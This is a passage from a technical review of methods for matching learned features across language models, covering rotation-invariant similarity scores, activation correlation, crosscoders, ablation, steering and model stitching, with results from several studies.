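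Even on new text, a flexible map can also make two models look more alike than they are. Suppose a feature is one hundredth as strong in the first model as in the second. A general linear map can multiply that component by 100 and make the models look alike, whereas a rotation preserves the difference in strength. A nonlinear map can even compute a feature that the first model never computed. Good agreement through a flexible map therefore shows that the first model contains enough information to predict the second model's vectors, but not that it represents the same features in the same way.

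General linear maps also treat atoms and probes differently. If activation vectors change by $M$, decoder directions change by $M$ too, but a probe $w$ has to become $(M^{-1})^\top w$ to give the same reading:

$$\big((M^{-1})^\top w\big)\cdot (Mx) = w\cdot x .$$

Under a rotation, encoder rows and probes transform by the same rule as decoder directions. Under a general map the rules differ, and applying the decoder rule to an encoder row or probe gives the wrong result.

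The data used for fitting also matter, because fitting a map to the latents being compared can hide differences between them. In the earlier example of two identical models, both SAEs have an "animal" atom, but one has a "dog" atom and the other a merged atom. A map fitted to the activation vectors is the identity, and it correctly leaves "dog" and the merged atom 45 degrees apart. If we instead fitted a rotation to the two pairs of atoms, each pair would be only 22.5 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.92. A general linear map would match both pairs perfectly.

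### The best match expected by chance

Some cosine similarity arises by chance because each atom is compared with thousands of others. The cosine between two random directions in $d$ dimensions is approximately normally distributed, with mean zero and standard deviation $1/\sqrt d$. The largest of $N$ such cosines is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{d}} .$$

For 16,384 latents in 768 dimensions, the chance-level cosine for a best match is 0.16. If a model were compared with a randomly rotated copy of itself, the best matches would have cosines of about that level, even though the copy has all the same features. A chance-level cosine is therefore no evidence that a feature is missing unless the models' coordinates have first been aligned.

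The chance level is far higher in small artificial examples. It is about two thirds for the 800 features in 20 dimensions that Song and colleagues used. The formula overestimates it at 0.82 because the normal approximation is poor in so few dimensions. Real activation vectors also tend to occupy some dimensions much more than others, which can raise the chance level. If 16,384 random atoms were confined to 50 of the 768 dimensions, the best match would have a cosine of about 0.5.

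A better baseline is to shuffle the pairing between the two models' tokens and repeat the whole procedure, including fitting the map. But a match can be far above chance and still be poor. For example, Song and colleagues' middling pairs had dissimilar labels.

### Scores that ignore rotation

Another approach avoids fitting a map and compares the relations among activation vectors within each model. *Centered kernel alignment* (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues introduced in 2019, is a widely used example. After subtracting each model's mean vector, its linear version computes the inner products between the vectors for every pair of inputs, $K_{ij} = x_i\cdot x_j$ in one model and $L_{ij} = y_i\cdot y_j$ in the other. The score is the cosine between the two tables:

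$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} L_{ij}^2}} .$$

Rotating a model's activations leaves their inner products unchanged, so CKA is 1 for a model and its rotated copy. Kornblith and colleagues argue that a similarity score should ignore rotations but not all linear maps, since the relative sizes of activations matter for the task. Scores based on canonical correlations ignore both. Nielsen and colleagues (2025) consider the best choice of score an open question that depends on the purpose of the comparison.

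CKA can't establish that two models share a particular feature, because it gives one number for the whole layer and is dominated by the directions with the most variance. Suppose two models share ten independent features, each with variance 1 and its own perpendicular direction. Each model also has one feature of its own, with variance 0.1. On a large dataset, CKA is

$$\frac{10}{10 + 0.1^2} \approx 0.999 ,$$

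although each model has a feature that the other lacks. If instead the models share one feature and each has 99 others of its own, all with variance 1, CKA is only 0.01, although the shared feature matches exactly.

#### The debate over Churchland's state spaces

Philosophers debated the same problem in the 1990s. Paul Churchland proposed that a concept is a location in a space whose axes are the activities of neurons, so two people have similar concepts if those concepts have similar locations. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that locations can be compared only if the axes are the same, and two brains have different neurons, probably in different numbers. If we identify the axes by what they represent, we need an account of when two axes represent the same thing, which is what Churchland's theory was meant to provide.

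Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell replied in *Content and cluster analysis* (2000) that the axes don't have to match. They trained small networks to classify colors, using different input formats and numbers of hidden units. For each network, they measured the distance between the hidden vectors for every pair of colors, then correlated one network's distances with another's. The correlations were often high even between networks with different input formats. Churchland had adopted this approach in his 1998 reply to Fodor and Lepore.

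Comparing relative distances answers the objection that spaces with different axes can't be compared, and CKA relies on a similar idea. But Laakso and Cottrell knew which vectors to compare because they had shown every network the same colors. Without such a pairing, we can identify points by their distances only if the arrangement has no symmetry. Seven evenly spaced points on a circle can be matched to another such set in 14 ways that preserve every distance, so if the points represented days of the week, we couldn't tell from the shape alone which one was Monday.

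### Two languages in one model

An experiment from 2026 shows that two sets of representations can share a subspace without sharing the directions within it. In *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, Riemenschneider and Frank trained small transformers on addition modulo 113, in which 100 + 20 gives 7. Each model learned the task in two artificial languages that shared no number tokens. Because both languages used the same residual stream, their representations could be compared without fitting a map between them.

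For each language and numerical answer, they averaged the final residual-stream vectors over all problems with that answer. The eight directions along which these averages varied most formed the language's answer subspace. Across 20 models, the mean cosine of the principal angles between the two languages' subspaces was 0.944, compared with 0.211 for random subspaces. But after they subtracted each language's mean, the average vectors for the same answer in the two languages had a mean cosine of only 0.015.

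A test called *cross-readout* gave the same result. Riemenschneider and Frank presented a problem in one language and checked which number token of the other language had the highest score. That token was correct about 1.1% of the time, where chance is 1/113, or about 0.9%.

The shared subspace was important to the models' calculations. Removing the subspace found for one language reduced accuracy in the other by 0.989. Removing a subspace found for the same language and task in a separately trained model reduced accuracy by only 0.001. The subspaces of separately trained models overlapped by 0.216, almost exactly chance, as we would expect if each model had its own orientation.

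The numbers didn't have to line up because addition stays correct when the numbers in one language are relabeled in certain ways. If we double every number, for example, 3 + 4 = 7 becomes 6 + 8 = 14, which is still correct. Modular addition allows 12,656 such relabelings, counting shifts as well as multiplications. Learning to add in both languages therefore gives no information about which tokens stand for the same number.

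Other operations remove some of this freedom. Subtraction identifies zero, because $a - a = 0$ under every allowed relabeling. In models trained on both addition and subtraction, the cosine for zero rose to 0.792, while the average for the other numbers was 0.032. Choosing the larger of two numbers removes the remaining freedom. For example, 57 is larger than 3, but doubling turns them into 1 and 6, which reverses their order. When Riemenschneider and Frank trained models on both this operation and addition, the mean cosine across all numbers rose to 0.843.

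Even then, cross-readout was correct only 12.5 per cent of the time. One likely reason is that the 113 answers are crowded into only about eight to ten effective dimensions, so a vector can have a cosine of 0.84 with the right answer and still be closer to a wrong one.

The alignment also affected whether classifiers transferred between the languages. The researchers kept the transformer's weights fixed, trained classifiers in one language to detect whether a sum was zero or one, and tested them in the other. With addition alone, accuracy was at chance, 50 per cent, for both targets. With subtraction added, accuracy rose to 86 per cent for detecting zero but stayed at 51 per cent for detecting one.

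## Matching by activation

Rotating a model's residual stream changes the direction of every feature but not the tokens on which each feature is present. Researchers can therefore compare separately trained models by checking whether two latents are active on the same tokens, without first aligning the models' coordinates.

### Why codes can agree when directions differ

Suppose two models represent the same features with different dictionaries. On each token, their activation vectors are

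$$x = Dz, \qquad y = D'z ,$$

with the same sparse code $z$. The atoms of $D$ and $D'$ can point in unrelated directions, and they can even have different numbers of dimensions, so that no cosine between them exists. But if the data identify both dictionaries, an ideal SAE on each model recovers $z$ up to order and scale. Correlation ignores scale, and matching the latents restores the order.

For example, dictionary learning found the same codes in Hillar and Sommer's compressed photographs even though the atoms looked like noise. Hillar and Sommer wanted to explain how one brain region could recover another's sparse representation through a limited number of connecting neurons. The receiving region can do this without information about the wiring. Two language models with the same features would be like two receiving regions with different wiring.

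SAEs achieve this only partly, even on a single model. Nelson and colleagues' TopK runs on Pythia-160M had a code overlap of 0.40, which implies that only about 23 of the 40 latents active on a token in one run had an active partner in the other. Two different models are unlikely to agree more than that.

### Correlating latents

The usual procedure is to run the same text through both models and record each latent's activation on every token. If $a_i(t)$ is the activation of latent $i$ in the first SAE on token $t$, and $b_j(t)$ is that of latent $j$ in the second, their Pearson correlation over $T$ tokens is

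$$\rho_{ij} = \frac{\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \big(a_i(t)-\bar a_i\big)\big(b_j(t)-\bar b_j\big)}{\sigma(a_i)\,\sigma(b_j)} ,$$

where the bars are means and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. Researchers then match the latents one to one, or simply give each latent its most correlated partner (*best matching*). *Mutual best matching* keeps a pair only if each latent is the other's best match.

If two latents are each either on or off, with activity on small fractions $p$ and $q$ of tokens and joint activity on a fraction $r$, their correlation is $\rho \approx r/\sqrt{pq}$. If a "dog" latent is active on 30 per cent of the tokens where an "animal" latent is active, and nowhere else, their correlation is about $\sqrt{0.3} \approx 0.55$. A correlation near 0.5 could therefore come from two noisy versions of one feature or from two clean features, one more general than the other.

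### Neurons in networks with different seeds

The method is older than SAEs. *Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) applied it to the units of four image classifiers that differed only in their initial weights and had accuracies between 58.6 and 58.9 per cent. Some units had nearly perfect counterparts in another network, but in the first layer 17 per cent had no counterpart with a correlation above 0.5. That share rose to 92 per cent in the fourth layer and was 75 per cent in the fifth.

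Where best matching and one-to-one matching disagreed, the one-to-one partner was often much worse. Li and colleagues suggest that two networks may use different numbers of units for the same subspace. If one has six units for faces and the other has five, one-to-one matching pairs the sixth unit with an almost unrelated one. They therefore also predicted each unit from a weighted sum of units in the other network, with a penalty that kept most weights at zero. This took an average of 4.7 units in the first layer and 2.5 in the second. Predictions for deeper layers were poor even without the penalty, so the experiment doesn't show whether those layers had learned different features or the fitting had failed.

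Correlation also misses some kinds of statistical dependence. Li and colleagues repeated the matching with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one activation reduces uncertainty about another. Seven of the eight best pairs in the first layer stayed the same.

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, did the same for language models. They correlated the MLP neurons of five GPT-2 models with different seeds over 100 million tokens. The best correlation among thousands of neurons is high partly by chance, so they subtracted the best correlation obtained after randomly mixing the neurons of each layer in the other model. The difference is the *excess correlation*. It was above 0.5 for only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 medium (1.3 per cent) and for 4.2 per cent of those in GPT-2 small. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that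 the cutoff is arbitrary, though *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), which follows five GPT-2 small models through training, also uses 0.5.

These *universal neurons* were rarely active and usually had clear meanings. One was active almost exactly when the previous token contained a comma. A neuron with a close partner in one model tended to have close partners in all the others. The other neurons typically had bell-shaped activation distributions, as we would expect from a sum of many unrelated features.

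### Why superposition lowers correlations

If neurons mix features, two models can share a feature without having any neurons that match. Suppose that a neuron in each model has the activation $f + \varepsilon$, where $f$ is a shared feature and $\varepsilon$ is the contribution of everything else the neuron responds to. If the variance of $f$ is $s$ times that of $\varepsilon$, and the two models' mixtures are unrelated, the correlation between the neurons is

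$$\rho = \frac{s}{1+s} .$$

It is 0.75 when $s = 3$, 0.5 when $s = 1$ and 0.2 when $s = \tfrac14$, although both models represent $f$ in every case.

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, built a theory of model size on this ratio, which they call the *isolation score*. They assume that a network has more features than neurons, and that the importance of the $r$-th most important feature falls as $r^{-\beta}$, with $\beta > 1$. Isolating a feature in one neuron has diminishing returns, and the total amount of isolation is limited by the number of neurons $N$. The best allocation is then

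$$s_r = \left(\frac{r_0}{r}\right)^{\beta} - 1 \quad \text{for } r < r_0, \qquad s_r = 0 \text{ otherwise},$$

where the cutoff $r_0$ grows in proportion to $N^{1/\beta}$. Larger models should therefore have more neurons that match across models, but these should make up a smaller share of the total.

Dravid and colleagues tested this on models from the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5 families, with about 100 million to 30 billion parameters. They paired models of similar size from different families, ran about 10 million tokens through each pair, and kept the neurons that were each other's best match. The number of matches grew as a power of the number of neurons, with exponents between 0.5 and 0.7. At an exponent of 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many matches, so the share of its neurons that match is about 60 per cent lower. Untrained networks had very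 few matches and did not show this trend.

The exponents alone only weakly support the theory, because nobody measured $\beta$ independently and every exponent below 1 is consistent with some value of $\beta$. A more informative test is the theory's separate prediction that, in larger models, the matched neurons become cleaner while the rest stay mixed. Dravid and colleagues found this pattern when they measured how strongly each neuron's output favors a few tokens. In one case study, a matched neuron in Pythia-6.9B identified JavaScript in a mixture of programming languages with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.98, while an unmatched neuron that also responded to JavaScript scored 0.09.

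The theory still assumes that MLP layers are in superposition, which Cammarata and Linsefors dispute. If most neurons each have one function, poor matches would need another explanation, such as models dividing the same subject matter into different functions.

### SAE latents in different language models

SAEs should help by separating the features that neurons mix. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* compared SAEs on pairs of models such as Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. The researchers matched each latent in one model with the most correlated latent in the other, then discarded pairs that responded mainly to punctuation, spaces or padding. They also required the two latents in a pair to share at least one of their five most activating tokens, and dropped latents that had the same partner. About 10 to 30 per cent of the pairs remained.

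The decoder directions provide a second check. If the pairing is right, the directions in one model should be arranged like their partners in the other. For middle layers of the two Gemma models, a canonical-correlation score for the two sets of directions was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairings. This is good evidence that the pairings are not arbitrary, because they were based on activations, while the score was computed from decoder weights. A stricter score, which compares the distances between directions within each model, was only 0.195, but still far above chance.

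But these scores cover only the latents in each dictionary that passed the filters. Some sets of pairs also had a canonical-correlation score of only 0.03, even though their mean correlation was about 0.6.

SAE quality also affected the results. Only 2 to 4 per cent of pairs remained after filtering for the researchers' own SAEs, trained on 100 million tokens, compared with 20 to 30 per cent for publicly available SAEs with far more training. Two of the researchers' SAEs, trained on the same layer of Pythia-70M and differing only in seed, had a mean score of 0.376, so a similar score for two different models would not show that the models differ.

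### Crosscoders

Crosscoders, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, make it unnecessary to match latents after training. For models A and B, the shared code and the two reconstructions are

$$z = \sigma\big(W_A x_A + W_B x_B + b\big), \qquad \hat x_A = D_A z + b_A, \qquad \hat x_B = D_B z + b_B .$$

Here $\sigma$ is a sparsifying rule such as ReLU. Each latent has a single activation on a token but two decoder directions, $d_A$ and $d_B$. Researchers usually call a latent shared if the two directions have similar lengths, and exclusive to one model if the other model's direction has length near zero.

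Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, compared a base model with its chat version using the measure

$$\Delta = \frac12\left(1 + \frac{\|d_{\text{chat}}\| - \|d_{\text{base}}\|}{\max(\|d_{\text{chat}}\|, \|d_{\text{base}}\|)}\right).$$

They counted latents as shared if $\Delta$ was between 0.4 and 0.6 and as chat-only if it was above 0.9.

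A crosscoder uses a single code for both models, so a latent's activations in the two models agree by construction, and correlating them can't test whether they match. The lengths of the latent's two decoder vectors show only that it helps reconstruct both models' activation vectors, and even this evidence is biased in ways that depend on the training objective.

#### Shared features that look exclusive

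The original crosscoder adds an L1 penalty proportional to $z_j\big(\|d_{\text{base}}\| + \|d_{\text{chat}}\|\big)$ for each latent $j$. Minder and colleagues identified two ways this penalty can make a shared feature look exclusive to the chat model.

In *complete shrinkage*, the penalty removes a weak contribution. Suppose a feature has strength $a$ in a model whenever it is present, and the crosscoder rebuilds it with strength $t$. Minimizing $(a-t)^2 + \lambda t$ gives $t = a - \lambda/2$, or zero if $a$ is smaller than $\lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.4$, a feature with strength 1 in the chat model and 0.1 in the base model is rebuilt with strengths 0.8 and 0, so it looks chat-only.

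In *latent decoupling*, the crosscoder uses different latents for the same feature in the two models. One shared latent adds $z\|d_{\text{base}}\| + z\|d_{\text{chat}}\|$ to the penalty. A base-only latent and a chat-only latent with the same activations together add the same amount, so the penalty does not favor the shared latent.

To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues tried to rebuild the base model's activations from supposedly chat-only latents. For each latent, they found the multiple $\beta$ of its contribution $z_j d_{\text{chat}}$ that best fits the base model's vectors, and divided it by the best multiple for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both. They also fitted the crosscoder's reconstruction and error separately. Shrinkage leaves the missing feature in the error, while decoupling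 leaves it in the reconstruction.

On layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, the L1 crosscoder had 3,176 chat-only latents, and most showed one or both problems. Minder and colleagues then trained a crosscoder with *BatchTopK*, which keeps only the largest activations in each batch of text. BatchTopK removes the direct penalty on decoder lengths. It also discourages decoupling, because two exclusive latents use two of the limited places while a shared latent uses one. Almost none of this crosscoder's chat-only latents showed either problem.

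The test fits a chat direction to the base model's vectors, so researchers comparing separately trained models would first have to fit a map between the two models' spaces.

#### Exclusive features that look shared

BatchTopK still has the opposite bias, toward shared latents, because an active latent that helps reconstruct both models usually lowers the total error more than one that helps with only one of them. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, measured this effect on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, of which 2.5 per cent were exclusive to each model. Every type of crosscoder they tested learned the exclusive concepts later than the shared ones.

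Their remedy, the *dedicated feature crosscoder*, reserves some latents for each model by fixing the other model's decoder directions for those latents at zero. It recovered more of the exclusive concepts, especially when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were concepts, but usually produced more false positives. Some of these were shared concepts assigned to reserved latents, and others matched no concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this tradeoff worthwhile for safety audits, where missing a difference is worse than investigating a false alarm.

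They also compared Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Qwen3-8B, which has a different architecture. The reserved latents included one in Qwen for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's narratives and one in Llama for American exceptionalism. An ordinary crosscoder found only one broad version of the Qwen latent. The 500 latents in the ordinary crosscoder that were most biased towards Llama still had, on average, 11 per cent of their combined decoder length in Qwen.

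However, the researcher sets the zero lengths in a dedicated crosscoder by design, so they are not evidence that a feature is exclusive. The researcher also chooses how many latents to reserve, so that number doesn't measure how much the two models differ. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore tested exclusivity separately, by checking whether a latent kept its effect on the output when linearly mapped into the other model. The reserved latents did better on this test than the ordinary crosscoder's most exclusive ones.

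Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, also conclude that a crosscoder overstates sharing, but their evidence is weaker. They separately trained an ordinary transformer and a *mixture of experts*, which uses only some of its MLP weights on each token. They base their conclusion on the many latents that had similar decoder lengths in both models but directions with a cosine near zero. But separately trained models have no common axes, so we would expect cosines near zero even for features they share. Their modified crosscoder gives some latents the same direction in both models, so the cosine for those latents is 1 whether or not the models agree.

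#### Which model activates a latent

A joint code also doesn't show which model makes a latent active. If $W_A x_A$ is large and $W_B x_B$ is zero, the latent can still be active, and it then contributes to both reconstructions. Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*, encountered this problem when comparing a small "student" model before and after it learned from a larger or better-trained "teacher". Their crosscoder had one input for the teacher and one for each version of the student.

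Leaving one student input empty doesn't work because the two versions' activations differed by only 7 to 12 per cent of their length. Training therefore determined the sum of the two encoder matrices but left their difference close to its random starting value. Yu and colleagues instead put the same version's activation in both student inputs and kept the teacher's input fixed, which cancels the undetermined difference.

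With this *swap readout*, the activation frequency of more than 98 per cent of the frequently used latents changed by less than 20 per cent, but about one in ten of the latents active on a given token changed. Two latents can therefore be active equally often without being active on the same tokens, so similar frequencies are a poor substitute for correlation.

### When correlation misleads

The correlation between two latents depends on the text sampled. Suppose one latent is active on French and another on both French and Spanish. On a sample with no Spanish, their correlation is 1, and adding more text without Spanish doesn't change that. If each language makes up 1 per cent of the sample, the correlation falls to 0.70. A researcher who suspects that two latents stand for different concepts has to include cases where one concept is present and the other is absent.

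A few very large activations can also dominate the correlation. Suppose two latents each have strength 1 on 1 per cent of tokens, and these two sets of tokens are unrelated. Both latents also have strength 30 on the first token of every document, which is one token in a thousand. Their correlation is 0.99, although the only pattern they share is activating at the start of a document. Some researchers remove padding and end-of-text tokens, which prevents part of this problem.

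Matching rare latents by activation takes much more text. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality* used 30,000 tokens for Pythia models. In a sample of that size, the rarest latents that Song and colleagues examined would most likely never be active, so their correlations would be undefined. A latent that is active only once can match another perfectly by chance. If each of 16,384 latents in the second SAE were active on one random token out of 30,000, about 42 per cent of the latents active only once in the first SAE would have a match with a correlation of 1. The paper's overall scores changed little with three times as many tokens or with text from another source, but those scores are averages, and their stability doesn't make the individual matches reliable.

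Different tokenizers create another difficulty, because the sum over tokens requires the same tokens in both models. If one tokenizer keeps "unbelievable" as a single token and the other splits it into "un" and "believable", the first model has one activation where the second has two. Many researchers avoid the problem by comparing only models with the same tokenizer. Dravid and colleagues instead mapped both models' activations to common positions in the text, and Jiralerspong and Bricken also aligned tokens before training. Such alignment can blur the activations of latents that respond to one part of a word.

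Labels can be compared even when two models use different tokenizers, so they are useful for finding candidate pairs of latents, but those pairs still need a comparison of activations. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality*, pairing latents by meaning alone worked in some cases but not consistently. Labels are also too coarse to distinguish some latents, such as the ones with coffee labels that responded to different words.

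### The control from untrained models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) show another weakness of labels in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of the same models with random weights. In the larger models, automatic labels scored about as well with random weights as with trained ones, which fits what Gerasimov and colleagues found on GPT-2. When Heap and colleagues gave every occurrence of a token a new random vector, the scores fell close to chance.

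With random weights, latents in every layer were mostly active on one token or a few, whereas in the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens. Heap and colleagues therefore conclude only that high label scores don't prove that a latent reflects something the model learned, not that SAEs find nothing of value in trained models.

The same problem affects matching by activation, because the code can stay the same when the dictionary changes, which is also what makes matching possible. Text is already sparse, because any particular word is rare. If a layer's input is $Dz$, multiplying it by a random matrix $W$ gives $(WD)z$, which has the same code, as in the compressed photographs. Heap and colleagues found in small experiments that random nonlinear layers also roughly preserve this sparse structure and may even strengthen it. A latent for the word "bank"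 in a trained model could therefore correlate perfectly with one in an untrained model. The match would show only that both models had received the word, since the untrained model has learned no features.

Researchers can control for this by matching each SAE against one from a randomized model. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality*, only about 1 per cent of pairs between a trained and a randomized Pythia-70M survived the filters. The fairer comparison is with the 2 to 4 per cent for other SAEs of similar quality trained for the paper, so the randomized model produced a quarter to a half as many matches. Public SAEs reached 20 to 30 per cent, but they had much more training. Some of the randomized model's matches may be due to its token embeddings, which kept their trained values. A latent is stronger evidence of a learned feature if it matches its counterpart in another trained model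 much better than it matches anything in a randomized one, especially if it responds to the same meaning in many different words.

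## Matching by causal effect

Under the causal criterion, two features are the same if intervening on them changes the models' outputs in the same way across contexts. Researchers have to intervene because two latents can be active on the same tokens even if only one of the models uses the information.

This criterion also avoids the rotation problem when two models have the same vocabulary, because their outputs then have the same coordinates, one logit for each token. If one model is a rotated copy of the other, removing a feature from the original changes the logits in exactly the same way as removing the rotated feature from the copy. The comparison therefore needs no map between the residual streams.

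### Ablation

Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, ablate one latent at a time in SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. In each context $c$ where latent $j$ is active, they replace the activation vector with the SAE's reconstruction $\hat x$ and run the remaining layers, $F_c$, to get the logits. They then subtract the latent's contribution, run the remaining layers again and take the difference:

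$$\Delta_j(c) = F_c(\hat x - z_j d_j) - F_c(\hat x) .$$

Both runs start from the reconstruction, so the difference doesn't include the effect of replacing the original vector with an imperfect copy.

To compare latents in two models, researchers can compute this difference for both on the same texts. They have to compare the effects context by context, because two latents can have the same average effect but different effects in each context. Suppose a latent in each model helps to copy an earlier word. Removing the first latent lowers the logit of "apple" by 2 when the word to copy is "apple", and the logit of "car" by 2 when the word to copy is "car". Removing the second latent lowers "car" by 2 in the "apple" context and "apple" by 2 in the "car" context. Averaged over the two contexts, the effects are identical, but within each context they have a cosine of zero.

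Two latents that neither model uses would also match, since removing them changes nothing. The criterion is informative only for latents with a measurable effect.

### Steering

Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activation vector, $x' = x + c\,d$, usually at every token. The same value of $c$ is not an equal dose in different models, because their activation vectors differ in length. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, report an average length of about 1,577 in Qwen3-1.7B and 35 in Llama 3.1 8B at the layers they steered. Adding 10 units is therefore a change of 29 per cent of the average length in Llama but only 0.6 per cent in Qwen.

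One way to choose the dose is to set the component along $d$ to its average value on text that has the feature. For a direction of length 1 and an average of $\bar z$, this gives

$$x' = x + (\bar z - x\cdot d)\,d .$$

Researchers can also take a direction from one model, transfer it to another with a fitted linear map, and check whether it steers the second model as it steered the first.

### Interchange interventions

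An interchange intervention copies part of an activation vector from one input to another. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced, learns which part to copy. It starts from a hypothesis about how the model solves a task, such as that it stores a count of the symbols it has seen. The researcher picks two inputs, a base and a source, and works out what the model should output for the base if its count were the source's. With a rotation $Q$ and a diagonal matrix $P$ that keeps the first few coordinates and zeroes the rest, the new vector is

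$$x' = Q^\top\big((I-P)\,Qx_{\text{base}} + P\,Qx_{\text{source}}\big) .$$

Gradient descent adjusts $Q$, but not the model, until the outputs match the predictions as often as possible. The score is the *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of new pairs on which the model gives the predicted output.

Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, extends the method to two models by giving each its own rotation:

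$$x'_B = Q_B^\top\big((I-P)\,Q_B x_B + P\,Q_A x_A\big) .$$

If model A has seen five symbols and model B three, B should behave after the swap as if it had seen five. Grant trains both rotations on swaps from A to B, from B to A and within each model, and reports the accuracy of the worst direction. Training on swaps within each model favors coordinates that the model itself uses.

In one experiment, models had to output as many symbols as they had just seen. Recurrent networks carry a running memory from token to token, and swapping counts between those trained from different seeds worked. Swaps between a recurrent network and a small transformer mostly failed, although their hidden vectors were fairly similar by CKA. This is probably because the transformer recomputes the count from the earlier tokens at every step, so changing one hidden vector doesn't affect its later outputs. A causal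 match therefore depends on both what a vector contains and what the rest of the network uses.

### Transferring latents, probes and steering vectors

In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) tested how well features carry over between a smaller and a larger model of the same family. *Model stitching* connects the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a simple trained map. They trained two such maps for each pair of models, $x \mapsto P_\uparrow x + b_\uparrow$ from the smaller to the larger and $x \mapsto P_\downarrow x + b_\downarrow$ back. The loss was the squared error in predicting the other model's activation vectors, plus a penalty that pushed the two maps to invert each other.

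The maps preserved much of the information needed to predict text. When activations from GPT-2 small passed into the later layers of GPT-2 medium, the loss was 3.08, almost the same as GPT-2 small's 3.07 but well above GPT-2 medium's 2.77.

#### Whole SAEs

To transfer an SAE to the larger model, Chen and colleagues map its activation vectors down, apply the smaller model's SAE and map the reconstruction back up. All the maps are linear apart from their offsets, so the result is itself an SAE, with encoder $W_{\text{enc}}P_\downarrow$ and decoder $P_\uparrow W_{\text{dec}}$. Without further training, it reconstructed the larger model's activations much less well than the original SAE had reconstructed the smaller model's:

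| Transfer | Unexplained variance, original model | Unexplained variance, new model |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M to Pythia-160M | 17% | 52% |
| GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium | 11% | 39% |
| Gemma 2 2B to Gemma 2 9B | 21% | 42% |

Some loss is unavoidable because the transferred atoms span at most as many dimensions as the smaller model has. Still, after further training on Pythia-160M, the transferred SAE reached about 90 per cent explained variance with 30 to 50 per cent less computation than an SAE trained from random weights.

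#### Probes and steering vectors

On average over eight classification tasks, a probe trained on Pythia-70M and applied to Pythia-160M's mapped activations was about as accurate as one trained on Pythia-160M itself. Probes that used only a few transferred latents did worse on programming code and language identification unless Chen and colleagues retrained them. But a probe only reads a model's activations, so its accuracy doesn't show that the model uses the information.

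Steering does test for an effect. For each of 20 European languages, Chen and colleagues subtracted a Gemma 2 model's average activations on English from its average activations on that language. They used the resulting vector to make the model answer English prompts in that language, then repeated the test with the vector from the other Gemma 2 model. The table gives the percentage of 163 answers that were in the target language. Without steering, it was at most 1 per cent.

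| Language | 2B, own vector | 2B, vector from 9B | 9B, own vector | 9B, vector from 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81 | 79 | 85 | 83 |
| Spanish | 74 | 69 | 80 | 69 |
| French | 83 | 77 | 9 | 69 |
| Swedish | 69 | 48 | 79 | 31 |
| Greek | 85 | 48 | 87 | 4 |
| Czech | 42 | 2 | 55 | 0 |
| Mean of all 20 | 54 | 29 | 32 | 22 |

Transfer worked almost perfectly for some languages and failed for others. It worked better for languages that are common in web text. Chen and colleagues fitted the maps on ordinary web text, which contains little Czech, so a failure could be due to either a poor map or a real difference between the models.

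Another problem is that a weak effect from a model's own vector is poor evidence that the feature is absent. The 9B model wrote French only 9 per cent of the time with its own vector, but 69 per cent of the time with the smaller model's vector. Italian, Dutch and Portuguese followed the same pattern. The 9B model clearly has a direction that makes it write French, but the usual method for finding one missed it.

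Transfer was also weaker for vectors that make a model follow formatting instructions. Chen and colleagues suspect that the maps handled the chat format's special tokens badly because the training text did not contain them.

#### Which latents carried over

Chen and colleagues also compared how well structural and semantic latents transfer. They had a language model rewrite sentences to change the meaning but keep the structure. They classed latents active on every version, such as one for the last comma in a list, as *structural* and the rest as *semantic*. To score each latent, they multiplied its activation by its direct contribution to the next token's logit, then measured the correlation between this product before and after transfer. Structural latents scored more consistently than semantic ones, which tended to transfer either very well or very badly. This fits the idea that larger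 models use their extra dimensions for more specific meanings.

This score doesn't come from an intervention, and it partly measures how accurate the map is. A transferred latent computes its activation from the larger model's vector after mapping it down, so an accurate map makes the activations agree even if an SAE trained on the larger model would never find that latent.

Chen and colleagues used ablation to study one latent in GPT-2 small that makes an attention head attend to the start-of-text marker, which effectively turns the head off. After transfer to GPT-2 medium, the latent had the same effect on one head but the opposite effect on another, so whether its function carried over depends on which head we examine.

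### Effects that change with the context

Subtracting $z_j d_j$ always moves the activation vector along the same line, but later layers can turn that movement into a different change in output in each context. Hoang and colleagues measured this variation by comparing each latent's effects across up to 64 contexts.

One study distinguishes *value-like* latents, which carry a fixed piece of information, such as the country a city is in, from *pointer-like* latents, which support an operation whose result depends on the prompt, such as copying. Across three types of SAE, 10,632 value-like latents had enough measurable effects to analyze. Only 25 of them changed the logits in one consistent direction, and about 19 per cent showed some other low-dimensional pattern. Of 239 latents selected from copying, labeling, rule-following and translation tasks, three had a consistent direction and three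 had effects confined to a few dimensions.

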